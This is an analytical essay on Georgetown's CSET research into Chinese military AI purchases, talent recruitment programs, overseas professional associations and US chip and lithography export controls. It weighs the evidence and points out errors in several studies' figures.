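# CSET research on China's military AI, talent programs and technology acquisition

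## The analysts, their sources and the background to their work

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research organization at Georgetown University in Washington, DC. It opened in January 2019 and studies how new technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI), affect national and international security. Much of its work concerns China: AI purchases by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the country's armed forces; the state's recruitment of scientists; and Chinese companies' sources of foreign technology and money. Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy studied military purchasing, Emily Weinstein studied talent programs and technology transfer, and Ngor Luong studied investment. They worked mostly from documents that Chinese agencies, companies and universities had made public.

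### CSET's money and methods

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $55 million over five years to start CSET and filed the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". CSET's first head was Jason Matheny, a former director of the US intelligence community's research agency (Muehlhauser, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, 2019). A later agreement added $42 million, which CSET said brought its total funding for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million. Dewey Murdick, who led the center by then, said this let researchers choose the most important topics instead of working to short-term deliverables. That probably mattered for the China work, since it is hard to imagine a client paying to collect tens of thousands of Chinese purchase records on the chance that a few hundred concerned AI.

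The donors have since changed. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) names two donors of $1 million or more for that year, Craig Falls and Google's charitable arm, and does not list Open Philanthropy under either of its names. Some smaller donors, including the defense contractor Leidos and the chipmaker Nvidia, have a commercial stake in the subject, though Nvidia gave less than $15,000. Under CSET's *Funding Policy*, the research agenda comes from policymakers' questions and the staff's own view of where data would help. The center does not lobby, but its publications may contain the researchers' recommendations, so the advice in the China studies is their own. Donors could still influence which topics get studied. Any influence on the results is easier to check, at least for the 2021 purchasing study, because CSET published the raw contract data on GitHub.

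*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) brought together an analyst, a software engineer and a translator, a combination typical of the center. Murphy came to CSET after 14 years at the Central Intelligence Agency and is its translation manager, according to CSET's *Ben Murphy* profile. The in-house team publishes full English translations, so readers who don't know Chinese can check an analyst's interpretation against the text. Sometimes a translation is itself the main finding. In 2018 the state-run *Science and Technology Daily* ran a series on 35 technologies that China depended on importing, and CSET's English version gave American readers a Chinese account of the country's weaknesses.

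Melot worked on language technology at MIT Lincoln Laboratory before joining CSET's data team, where she automated the pipelines that collect and process documents in bulk. She later became technical lead of the Emerging Technology Observatory, the center's set of public data tools. CSET's *Jennifer Melot* page now lists her among its alumni.

Analysts have since used language models for some of the sorting. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) combined keyword searches with a language model to find AI-related award notices, which are published when a supplier wins a contract. They used other models to extract the winner, the bidders and the price, and checked a subset by hand. They relied on companies' own websites and business registration records to identify ownership.

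The collection contains no classified contracts, and McFaul and colleagues accept that it almost certainly understates what the Chinese defense sector buys. Chinese corporate ownership is also opaque, so some firms that report no state owner will have one. The published contracts are still good evidence that a practice exists, but much weaker evidence that it is growing, because the share of purchases that the PLA chooses to publish can change from year to year.

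### From research into government

Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Luong all left CSET to work for the US government, which they had been advising. According to CSET's *Ryan Fedasiuk* profile, Fedasiuk's research covered military AI, the US position in East Asia, and China's influence operations and efforts to acquire foreign technology. From 2022 to 2024 he advised the State Department on relations with China and was the government's main contact with the Chinese Embassy, according to the Federalist Society's *Ryan Fedasiuk* page. He is now a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, and teaches open-source intelligence methods at Georgetown.

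Weinstein, who worked on CSET's tracker of Chinese talent programs, became the center's Commerce Department Fellow. According to CSET's *Emily S. Weinstein* page, she and the lawyer Kevin Wolf argued during her time there for a new multilateral export control regime. In the same period, she and Ainikki Riikonen of the Center for a New American Security wrote that the Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign of prosecutions over espionage and undisclosed Chinese ties, was counterproductive for American innovation. Weinstein later advised the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. She now directs the technology and innovation team at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security.

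Luong managed CSET's research on AI investment. According to CSET's *Ngor Luong* page, she also testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission about Chinese investment in military uses of AI. She worked in the State Department's Office of the Chief Economist, then joined the commission as a senior policy analyst.

### Intelligentization and military-civil fusion

Chinese defense writers divide military modernization into three successive, often overlapping phases. Mechanization equips the forces with modern vehicles, ships and aircraft. Informatization adds information technology for better command, precision strikes, and operations in space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. Intelligentization adds AI and related technologies. According to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's 2017 congress that the PLA should reach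 basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020, and in the same speech urged it to speed up intelligentization.

PLA writers do not use the word "intelligentization" consistently, so researchers have to decide what counts as military AI. McFaul and colleagues include any contract that supports the development or deployment of AI-enabled or autonomous technology, which covers virtual reality platforms, logistics systems and smart manufacturing as well as drones and language models. A narrower definition would produce smaller totals from the same records.

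Military-civil fusion is the policy of joining civilian and defense industry, research and capital so that each can use the other's advances. It grew out of Deng Xiaoping's 1978 policy of encouraging military-linked state firms to make civilian and dual-use goods, partly to help the economy and partly to make a wasteful arms industry more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced fusion under its present name in 2007, and Xi made it a pillar of defense policy. Xi wants the two sectors to strengthen each other within an "integrated national strategic system", whereas Deng wanted arms makers to help the civilian economy. Xi's policy includes procurement reform meant to let civilian firms compete for defense contracts. Officials have used the term less in public in recent years, for unclear reasons, but McFaul and colleagues see no change in the aims.

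Analysts disagree about whether fusion is a working system or mostly an ambition. Bresnick and McFaul (2025) took the first view in *Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Military*, an opinion piece for *Foreign Policy*. In a passage that CSET reprinted, they wrote that their data "leaves little doubt" that fusion is now a reality in Beijing. They had found many AI suppliers to the PLA that reported no state ownership. Their best example is Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker that began in 2016 and sold the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone, to the PLA Rocket Force. The PLA had historically bought weapons systems only from state-owned enterprises.

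*Overtaking on the Curve*, Lee's 2023 study of Chinese defense AI, is more doubtful about results. Lee reported that most Chinese analysts and many foreign ones judged the PLA to be far from any revolutionary use of AI and still struggling with institutional reform. He assessed what the PLA manages to do with AI in general, not fusion in particular, whereas Bresnick and McFaul looked at who sells to it. Both findings could be right, since a military could buy from hundreds of start-ups and still fight much as before.

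The stronger challenge to the opinion piece comes from the CSET study behind it. A month earlier, McFaul and colleagues had written that it was unclear whether fusion policy was responsible for the newcomers' success. Smaller firms still faced high barriers, and state-owned companies remained sheltered from competition, especially for major weapons. Two-thirds of the companies without reported state ownership appeared after 2010, when Beijing was courting civilian suppliers but China's private technology industry was also booming, and contract records cannot separate the two causes. Even Tengden is an awkward example, since its founder had been a deputy director at a state aircraft design institute and two regional governments invested in it. The records establish that private firms and civilian universities sell AI to the PLA, but not that a policy brought them there, so the study's more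 cautious position is better founded.

### Three US lists and their limits

The studies repeatedly check Chinese organizations against three US government lists, which have different legal effects. A company can be on one but not the others.

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organizations to which exports need a license. It is an end-user control, meaning that it depends on who receives the item rather than what the item is. The Treasury Department keeps a list of Chinese military-industrial companies whose publicly traded securities Americans may not buy or sell, under an executive order of June 2021. The Defense Department keeps the third list under Section 1260H of the defense authorization act for 2021, which requires it to identify Chinese military companies operating in the United States. Being on this list does not in itself block exports or investment, but it damages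 a company's reputation, and a later law bars the Defense Department from contracting with listed companies starting in June 2026.

All three identify companies by name, so they can easily miss some. CSET reported that only 8 percent of the AI suppliers in the 2021 purchasing study appeared in US export control and sanctions regimes. Subsidiaries of listed organizations can also be missed. In 2025 the Commerce Department issued an Affiliates Rule to extend its restrictions to companies that listed organizations own, but suspended it less than two months later during trade negotiations with Beijing. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* gives 10 November 2026 as the postponed effective date.

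Fedasiuk's recent work on chipmaking starts from the same weakness and proposes to stop relying on names. In the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), he and Julia Torres examine lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon wafers with light. Since 2019, the Netherlands has barred the Dutch firm ASML from selling China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Chinese chipmakers have instead bought ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines and expose the critical layers of a chip two to four times to obtain finer features. This is expensive, and as few as one chip in five may work, but Huawei and its suppliers have been willing to pay. ASML shipped 129 suitable machines worldwide in 2024, and Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese buyers acquired about 90 of them, based on China's 70 percent share of sales.

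They recommend that Congress direct regulators to control the machines by measurable performance rather than by the buyer's declared use. They also want a presumption that exports of advanced lithography equipment to any customer in China will be refused, since companies not listed for export restrictions can now buy equipment that listed companies cannot. They would stop ASML from servicing machines already in China, because the machines need specialized maintenance about every six months. They concede that this would reduce ASML's revenue, anger the Dutch government and probably bring Chinese retaliation.

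Fedasiuk has since gone further. At an April briefing summarized in *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026), by the advocacy group FDD Action, he called selling Chinese laboratories the chips they need to train better models "a fool's errand" and welcomed the idea of Congress writing the controls into law. By July, Fedasiuk and Torres were warning in *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (2026) that Huawei was close to making advanced AI chips by the millions, even though the ban on the newest machines had held.

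A Lawfare article argues that the kind of measures Fedasiuk favors, such as Entity List designations, restrict what enters China but cannot weaken the domestic incentives that drive its AI industry, and may reinforce them. The speakers at the April briefing pointed out that Xi's campaign for technological independence began before nearly all the US controls, which partly answers this objection. The controls did not start the campaign, though they could still have strengthened it.

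Luong (2026) raises different doubts in *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission that describes two cycles. In the first, cheap, openly released Chinese models attract users, whose use helps improve the models. In the second, AI in factories, logistics and robots generates industrial data for better models. Chip controls mainly affect the first. If useful models need less and less computing power, China could gain from the second even if the controls work as intended. Luong presents this as a possibility and does not argue for dropping the controls. But she now draws attention to the factories that use AI, while her former colleague Fedasiuk focuses on the machines that make chips.

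The CSET research rests on three kinds of evidence. Purchase records show who won a published military contract or what a military buyer asked for, but not whether the product worked. Recruitment documents show what Chinese authorities offer and which experts they want, but rarely what knowledge a recruit passed on. Investment transactions show which investors backed which companies, but often don't show how much each investor paid or what help came with the money.

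## What Chinese military purchase records show

### From 66,207 notices to 343 contracts

For *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk and colleagues collected 66,207 notices published by PLA units and state-owned defense companies between 30 March and 1 December 2020. They focused on the 18,354 public award notices, which are better evidence than calls for bids that a buyer got something. They excluded awards marked confidential or secret because these contained little more than a title.

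The researchers searched the contract names for 14 terms, including the Chinese words for "intelligent", "unmanned" and "learning", and found 523 matches. Many had nothing to do with AI. "Learning", for instance, matched contracts for military education as well as machine learning. After a closer look, the researchers removed 180, which left 343 contracts, or 1.9 percent of the public awards. The search misses AI purchases whose names contain none of the terms. It also includes some doubtful ones, such as off-the-shelf drones, and the researchers acknowledged that it was unclear how much machine learning, if any, went into the vehicles that the notices called intelligent.

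China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, a state-owned maker of rockets and missiles, placed 82 of the 343 AI orders, more than any branch of the armed forces. The five main branches together placed 188. AI made up 5 percent of those branches' public contracts, compared with 1.9 percent for the whole sample.

CSET sorted the contracts by use. Autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft, accounted for 121, intelligence and surveillance for 63, maintenance and logistics for 38, information and electronic warfare for 29, simulation and training for 22, command and control for 15, and automated target recognition for 14. Another 41 fit no category. To check the labels, CSET had Elicit, an AI research assistant, learn from some of them and predict the others. Its predictions matched CSET's labels half the time, and 62 percent of the time after one author reviewed the disagreements. The labels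 are therefore probably reliable enough to show that there were more contracts for autonomous vehicles than for intelligence and surveillance, but not to rank command and control above automated target recognition.

The Ground Force bought a decision-making model for battalion and company commanders from 4Paradigm, a large Chinese AI company. In the command-and-control contracts that gave enough detail to judge, the software seemed meant to help human commanders rather than replace them. CSET suspected that the most important command systems were secret, and it supplemented the contracts with companies' advertisements. These are weaker evidence because an advertised product may never have had a military buyer, although the companies did claim the PLA as a client or partner.

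Fedasiuk and colleagues also concluded that the PLA hoped to use AI to erode the American advantage in undersea warfare and to jam US sensors and networks. Only five contracts were for autonomous underwater vehicles, so the undersea argument depends heavily on PLA writings, research papers and public tests, such as an underwater drone's 37-day voyage in the South China Sea. On jamming, the study's conclusion wrongly names information operations and control of the electromagnetic spectrum as the largest group of contracts. They counted only 29 contracts in this group, which puts it fourth.

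### The $1.6 billion estimate

CSET estimated from these records that the PLA was likely spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related equipment. China's official defense budget for 2021 was $209 billion, and in 2017, the last year with detailed figures, 41 percent of the budget went to equipment. If that proportion held, the 2021 equipment budget was about $86 billion. AI contracts made up 1.9 percent of public awards, and applying that share to the equipment budget gives just over $1.6 billion.

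This calculation works only if AI's share of contracts equals its share of spending, and nothing in the records supports that. A notice for ball bearings adds as much to the contract count as one for a combat drone. The equipment budget also pays for major weapons programs that probably never appear in public notices.

The contracts themselves add up to far less than the estimate. Of the 343, 205 listed a price, for a total of about $49 million, or roughly $240,000 each. (A footnote gives the same total as 3.5 billion yuan, which is ten times too high.) If the other 138 had the same average price and purchases continued at the same rate for a full year, the total would be about $120 million, less than a tenth of the estimate. Secret programs and research spending might account for the rest, as *Harnessed Lightning* expects. The paper also calls its estimate a minimum, but it is not one, because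 it depends on the share chosen. Using the service branches' 5 percent would give $4.3 billion.

The comparison with the United States is even weaker. Fedasiuk and colleagues at CSET described Chinese investment as "roughly equivalent to that of the U.S. military", using a range of $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion for China. The upper figure came from an earlier CSET estimate of the most China could have spent on defense AI research in 2018. For the United States, they cited budget analyses that found $800 million to $1.3 billion for AI in 2020, and another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems.

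According to a footnote, most analysts of the American budget count autonomy separately from AI, whereas the Chinese figure includes it. Autonomous vehicles were the largest group in the Chinese sample, so the fair comparison is with the American total for AI and autonomy, $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. The two countries' ranges overlap only between $2.5 billion and $2.7 billion. Lower Chinese prices would narrow the gap, but the evidence does not establish parity.

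### Small suppliers and American chips

The findings about suppliers are firmer because they depend on who won contracts, not on prices. The 2021 study identified 273 suppliers, of which 166 (61 percent) were private companies, though its text mistakenly calls that percentage a share of contracts. Two-thirds of the private companies were founded in 2010 or later, and most had fewer than 50 employees. Of all the suppliers, 22 (8 percent) were on the US lists.

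Beijing Zhongtian Yonghua, a supplier on none of the lists, won an order for intelligent sensor equipment from China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, which the Defense Department does list. A Chinese business directory describes Zhongtian Yonghua as a dealer in imported instruments, mainly from American and Japanese makers. It is unclear from the notice whether this order contained American parts, but a listed buyer could get them through such a dealer.

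*Silicon Twist* (2022), which Fedasiuk wrote with Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu, looked for the same problem in AI chips, the specialized semiconductors used to train machine learning systems. The paper examined 24 public contracts from 2020 and could identify 97 individual chips. Nearly all were designed by four American companies, Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi, and made in Taiwan and South Korea. The paper found no public record of a PLA unit or state defense company ordering a high-end AI chip from a Chinese designer such as Huawei.

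Ninety-seven chips is a small number, and the missing Chinese chips may have been in unpublished orders. But the paper's case against relying on end-user controls did not depend on a large number. Chips are hard to track, and if a regulator blocks one dealer, many others can take its place. The PLA also often buys finished AI systems from universities and private companies. Those suppliers buy American chips themselves, and a rule about military end users does not easily catch them.

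The paper argues that a crackdown on the PLA's suppliers would be impractical for these reasons. It also rejects an embargo on chip exports to China, because that would alienate partners in the region and endanger the American chip industry. Instead, it proposes collecting more open-source intelligence and controlling chips by their physical and technical characteristics, whoever the buyer is. It argues that such controls would need allies' support to work.

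In October 2022, four months after the brief came out, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export chips to China if they exceeded set levels of computing performance and data-transfer speed. Like the proposal, the rules depended on what a chip could do. They were not a general embargo, since companies could still sell weaker chips, but the United States acted before its allies had agreed to do the same. The resemblance and the timing do not show that the brief influenced the rules.

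Chip designers can also make chips that fall just below a technical limit. Nvidia designed its H20 chip specifically to meet the US limits for China, as Becher notes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

### Three samples that do not make a trend

CSET has since studied purchase records twice more, using much larger samples. McFaul and colleagues examined 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. About three-quarters listed a price, and those prices totaled $535.5 million. They researched the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts and classified any company that did not report being state-owned as a "nontraditional vendor".

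The 243 nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts. Research institutions won 423, and the published averages imply about 410 for state firms, so nontraditional vendors won slightly under half of the total. State firms received most of the money, $242.9 million, compared with $100.8 million for nontraditional vendors and $43.4 million for research institutions. The average contract for state firms was worth about $747,000, more than four times the average for either of the other groups.

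The label "nontraditional" can mislead. iFlytek Digital had the most contracts in this group, with 20. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company on the Entity List since 2019, until it was sold in 2021. iFlytek executives were among its owners after the sale.

McFaul and colleagues also found that all three groups won just over 60 percent of the contracts they bid on, and inferred from this that state firms face real competition. That inference is weak because the notices name at most three bidders, and the researchers compared only organizations that had won at least twice, which would raise any group's success rate.

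*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests for proposals (RFPs) from the same two years, rather than awards. In an RFP, a buyer describes what it wants.

| | Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2021 | McFaul and colleagues, 2025 | Probasco and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 343 award notices | 2,857 award notices | More than 9,000 RFPs |
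| Period | April–November 2020 | January 2023–December 2024 | January 2023–December 2024 |
| Selection | 14 keywords, then manual checks | Hundreds of keywords and a language model, with some manual checks | Same method as in 2025 |
| Suppliers | 166 of 273 were private | Among repeat winners, nontraditional vendors won the most contracts and state firms the most money | Not studied |
| Uses | Seven, with counts | Examples only | Described without counts |
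| Sources | Contract data published | Keyword lists published | Source documents not cited |

The table's figures from the 2021 and 2025 studies are not directly comparable. The 2021 study found about 43 AI awards a month and the 2025 study about 119, but the later search used a broader definition of AI and far more keywords, including general ones such as "simulation", "server" and "data". The private share of suppliers was 61 percent in the 2021 study and 72 percent in the 2025 study. However, the earlier figure covers every supplier and the later one only repeat winners, and the studies classified ownership differently. PLA purchases of AI may well have grown a great deal since 2020, but these studies don't show by how much.

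Comparing years within the 2025 study is safer because it used one method throughout. Some notices from early 2023 were missing, so the study compared May to December of each year. The number of published contracts rose from 1,039 to 1,249. The study reports this as a 16 percent increase, but it is 20 percent. (Dividing by the later figure gives 16.8 percent, which may explain the mistake.) The value of the awards rose by 12.5 percent. Both increases cover published contracts only.

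### What the PLA asks for and what it can use

Award notices often give little more than a title and a price. Requests for proposals are much more informative, and Probasco and colleagues were surprised at how openly the PLA described sensitive projects. One buyer wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted an "intelligent deepfake system" that would let operators put one person's face on another, using a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. Many requests concerned finding ships and submarines, often by combining data from several kinds of sensor. Others concerned working out a satellite's orbit and likely equipment.

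Most of the budgets were small, and buyers often wanted delivery in three to six months. The researchers took this as a sign that the PLA was experimenting and probably trying to attract commercial suppliers. However, many requests required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excluded newer companies from those contracts.

The researchers did not count requests by use, because some documents were vague and others covered several uses, so readers have to trust their sense of what was common. They also did not cite the documents, which are no longer online and which they considered sensitive. This makes the quotations hard to check, though the researchers invited readers to contact them about sources. They acknowledged that in the short requests about space, "algorithm" might refer to AI or to ordinary orbital mechanics, and that the Chinese word for "target" can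 mean any object a sensor detects, but they generally included such requests.

For the 2026 study, Probasco and colleagues set out to examine command, surveillance and targeting, and left most requests about autonomous vehicles for later work. Command and control therefore takes up much of that study, whereas it accounted for only 4 percent of the contracts in the 2021 one. This difference is not evidence of a change in the military's priorities.

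They recommended that the United States invest in deceiving and resisting Chinese sensors, and talk to Beijing about the risks of software that advises commanders. They also argued that Washington may have to rethink how it sends signals in a crisis if Chinese leaders come to rely on AI to interpret foreign events. This advice is reasonable as a precaution, but it goes further than the evidence supports, since an RFP does not show that anyone built the system.

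Sam Bresnick, who worked on both later studies, had already examined the obstacles to China's military use of AI in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). He read dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare and found Chinese defense experts worried about whether their own forces could use the technology. They saw problems with military data, sensors, communications networks and testing, and doubted that commanders could trust the results.

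These writers may have had reasons to stress weaknesses, such as winning funds to fix them, and they wrote before the latest models existed. But better models alone do not supply combat data or secure networks. According to the 2021 study, for example, the PLA had struggled to obtain the radar signatures that some weapons need to recognize targets, partly because it has so little operational experience. Many of the later requests, for data collection and for sensors that work together, look like attempts to solve the problems that Bresnick's experts described. They could equally be signs of progress or of how much work remained.

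### Nvidia chips and the present export rules

In April 2026, as Congress considered new chip restrictions, McFaul and Bresnick published *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. They argued that American chips reach the PLA in two ways.

CSET reported finding hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware in Chinese military purchase records from 2023 to 2026. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which need a US export license, for research on modeling electromagnetic and infrared signatures with Chinese language models. In July 2025, another buyer requested a server with H20s. A year earlier, a PLA unit had instead sought 10 million core hours of supercomputing time from a supplier able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips, so it would not have needed to import anything.

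Civilian AI models give the PLA an indirect way to benefit from American-designed chips. PLA units have requested systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies for tasks such as translating, carrying out cyberattacks and controlling groups of unmanned vehicles. The companies trained many of these models, including DeepSeek's, on American-designed chips.

The requests show that some PLA units want American chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on these chips, for security reasons, and does not need them to build up its forces. The requests do not disprove his claim about need. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledged that they could not measure from public documents how much American hardware the PLA uses, and many of the requests they read required domestic technology. They promised fuller studies of the PLA's requests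 for language models and computing resources.

Of their two arguments, the one about civilian models better supports broad chip controls. A dealer could fill an order for 16 chips under almost any export rules, and a laboratory that only wants to run an existing model may not need many more. Training a leading model takes far more chips, so controls have a better chance of slowing the companies whose models the PLA adopts. But controls also hurt civilian users, and they become less effective as Chinese companies move to domestic chips. McFaul and Bresnick reported that Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, was said to be training models on Huawei chips.

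US policy has meanwhile loosened. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed that decision three months later, according to Becher. In December 2025 it made it possible to license H200 exports. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export controls, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

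On 14 July 2026, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August, Beijing was letting some in under case-by-case import licenses, but Chinese buyers had to keep most of the chips Washington had licensed outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Chinese policy was therefore holding back shipments that the United States was willing to allow.

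In November, a House committee released records showing that between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved licenses to export more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so the total does not show how many chips China received.

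## Talent programs and the transfer of know-how

After 1978 China let its students go abroad in the hope that they would come home with new skills, but many stayed abroad. Talent programs are one official response. Through them, the state or the Communist Party offers researchers and other experts money or posts in return for work that benefits China.

### How recruitment works and when it breaks the law

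According to *China's Approach to Tech Talent Competition* (Zwetsloot, 2020), the Party's Organization Department has been active in recruitment since the early 2000s. Ministries, provinces, cities and universities run programs too. The best known, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 with a target of 2,000 recruits within ten years. A Chinese university that wanted a particular scientist applied to the government, which judged the candidate against national priorities and paid part of the cost if it approved. Recruits could expect signing bonuses, high salaries, research money, and help with housing and their children's education. Some had to move to China full-time, while others had to spend only a couple of months a year there.

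Many recruits break no rules. They sign a contract with a Chinese university, leave their old job and move, as The Strategist's *Turning the spotlight on China's global effort to recruit scientists* (2020) points out. Problems usually arise when a scientist takes a second job in China without telling the first employer or the agency funding the research. Texas A&M University found more than 100 staff and visiting scholars with links to Chinese recruitment programs, five of whom had disclosed them. Failing to tell an employer may only breach a contract or university policy, but lying to a federal agency is a crime. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, had a Thousand Talents contract worth $50,000 a month, plus living expenses and $1.5 million for a laboratory in Wuhan. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of lying to federal authorities and of tax offenses, but he was not charged with joining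 the program. Another case involved outright theft. Chinese intelligence officers used a Thousand Talents scholar to steal American aviation technology.

### A catalog of more than 250 programs

CSET's *Chinese Talent Program Tracker*, which Weinstein released in November 2020, is a searchable catalog of China's talent programs. She compiled it from the websites of Chinese government bodies, universities and state media. For each program, she tried to record who oversaw it, when it began, how many people it aimed to recruit each year, what it offered them, and any age, degree, citizenship or residence requirements, though some entries have gaps.

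The first release covered 43 national programs, and Weinstein had found more than 200 others at lower levels of government. In an article on CSET's website, she argued that the Thousand Talents Plan was "merely a tiny piece" of this network. The available headcounts roughly support her. Zwetsloot put the plan's recruits at about 7,000, and The Strategist reported that all the programs together had recruited more than 60,000 scientists since 2008. By those figures, the plan would account for about one recruit in nine.

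Weinstein's count of 250 includes any party or state initiative to build up China's pool of talent, so it covers some programs for Chinese citizens already living in China as well as those that recruit abroad. She also found that "overseas" in a program's name often refers to the Chinese diaspora, while "foreign" refers to people who are not Chinese citizens. An American official who treats the two words as synonyms can misjudge whom a program is for.

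A catalog of programs also cannot show how many people joined them or what knowledge was transferred, since recruitment targets only record how many people officials hoped to recruit. Weinstein's article cites an estimate that Chinese theft of intellectual property costs the United States $225 billion to $600 billion a year, and calls talent programs "key vectors" of technology transfer, but the tracker does not attribute any part of that sum to them.

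Such a catalog has probably also become harder to compile. According to CSET, Weinstein told *Science* that Chinese information on recruitment seemed to start disappearing around the time the US Justice Department launched its China Initiative in 2018.

### Helping China from abroad

Since the 1990s Chinese officials have encouraged expatriates to "serve the nation" without coming home. The Spring Light program, for instance, lets doctoral students and academics keep their positions overseas as long as they bring or pass on useful information or technology. *Overseas Professionals and Technology Transfer to China* (Fedasiuk and Weinstein, 2020) examines one channel for this help, the professional associations that Chinese engineers, scientists and entrepreneurs form abroad.

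CSET researchers found 208 associations, copied the "About Us" pages of those that had them, and searched the text for keywords. The search found that 126 associations, or 61 percent, advertised that they transferred technology to China. Of these, 102 mentioned exchanging technical information, 67 mentioned bringing scientists to China, and 27 mentioned specific talent plans. Some mentioned more than one. Fewer than a third of the 126 were in the United States.

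The 61 percent is probably too high, because some of the keywords were very broad. The phrase "exchange and cooperation" was enough to count a group as exchanging technical information. "Overseas Chinese", which one would expect on almost any diaspora association's website, counted as evidence that a group brought scientists to China, and "Belt and Road Initiative" counted as naming a talent plan. Most of the sample also came from two federations of associations and from groups that a Chinese recruitment plan had contacted, so it leaned toward groups with official ties. Fedasiuk and Weinstein acknowledged that their findings applied only to the 208 groups in the sample.

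Their comparison of Chinese and English websites is more telling. Of 53 associations with pages in both languages, 20 left substantial material out of the English version, and 19 of those 20 mentioned technology transfer only in Chinese. The Canada-China Sci-Tech Alliance said only on its Chinese pages that key members had won places in the Thousand Talents Plan. Lazy translation may explain some of the omissions but is unlikely to explain all of them.

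The study's estimate of 145,000 members also calls for caution. Fifty-five associations reported a total of 123,440, and Fedasiuk and Weinstein added about 20,000 for the 71 that gave no figure. Anyone who belongs to two associations is counted twice. As Fedasiuk and Weinstein acknowledge, members may not know that their association advertises technology transfer, and groups for Japanese and Israeli professionals do much the same things. They could not tell from public information which associations were acting for the Party, and they recommended only further research, particularly on links to military-civil fusion.

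### Universities that supply the arms industry

Later in 2020, the same two analysts studied people who go to work directly for China's defense companies. CSET's *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce* uses 2019 employment data from 45 elite Chinese universities. State-owned defense companies hired about 6,000 graduates from 29 of these universities that year and preferred those with advanced degrees. Three-quarters of the hires, about 4,500, came from the "Seven Sons of National Defense", seven universities under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

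Fedasiuk and Weinstein also found that 13 American technology companies, including Google, Intel and Microsoft, set up training projects with the Seven Sons in 2018 and 2019. Most of the projects trained teachers or developed courses in subjects such as machine learning and chip design. The two analysts warned that American companies might be unintentionally helping China's military modernize through their subsidiaries' work with these universities.

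The study began with a different concern, that Chinese students would train in the United States and then return home to work for the military. Its hiring figures cannot establish whether this happens, because they do not show which graduates had studied abroad. American universities and companies can still use the figures when choosing partners, to see which universities send the most people into the arms industry.

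It is less clear how far to act on this, because the study also found that the vast majority of China's civilian universities had some connection to the defense industry. A ban on working with any university that has such a connection would cover nearly the whole system. A 2020 presidential proclamation restricted visas for students linked to military-civil fusion but did not specify which institutions it meant. CSET's *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* assumed it targeted a small number of universities on the Entity List, including the Seven Sons. Even for those seven, Murphy, in *The Seven Sons of National Defense*, advises American universities to be cautious but not to refuse every collaboration.

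### From a Chinese request to a foreign supplier

Some Chinese organizations want a particular technology and have no idea who makes it. China's Ministry of Science and Technology employs more than 140 science diplomats to help them, as Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi (2021), in *China's Foreign Technology Wish List*, explain. (Anna Puglisi had been the US government's national counterintelligence officer for East Asia.)

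A Chinese company first fills out a form that describes the technology it needs, states whether the other country restricts its export, and specifies a kind of cooperation, such as joint research or buying key know-how. The company can name a foreign partner or ask the diplomats to find one. The ministry passes these needs to its staff abroad, who look for suitable companies and laboratories and file reports on them. The ministry then publishes the reports in a monthly bulletin for Chinese firms.

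A Chinese utility that wanted to improve its wastewater treatment plants, for example, could tick "resources and environment" on the form and ask for a search. On 29 September 2016, diplomats at the Chinese consulate in Houston recommended that Chinese firms cooperate with Drylet, an American company that sells biocatalysts for treating wastewater. On 9 November 2017, Drylet signed a cooperation agreement with Nanjing Hoyo, a municipal utilities investment group.

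The study doesn't show that the diplomats' work led to the agreement, although it looks that way. It reproduces a blank form, not one completed by Nanjing Hoyo, so there is no evidence that the company had asked for anything. The agreement came out of a delegation of chief executives led by a former US cabinet official. The consulate's report may have helped bring the two sides together, or they may have met without it.

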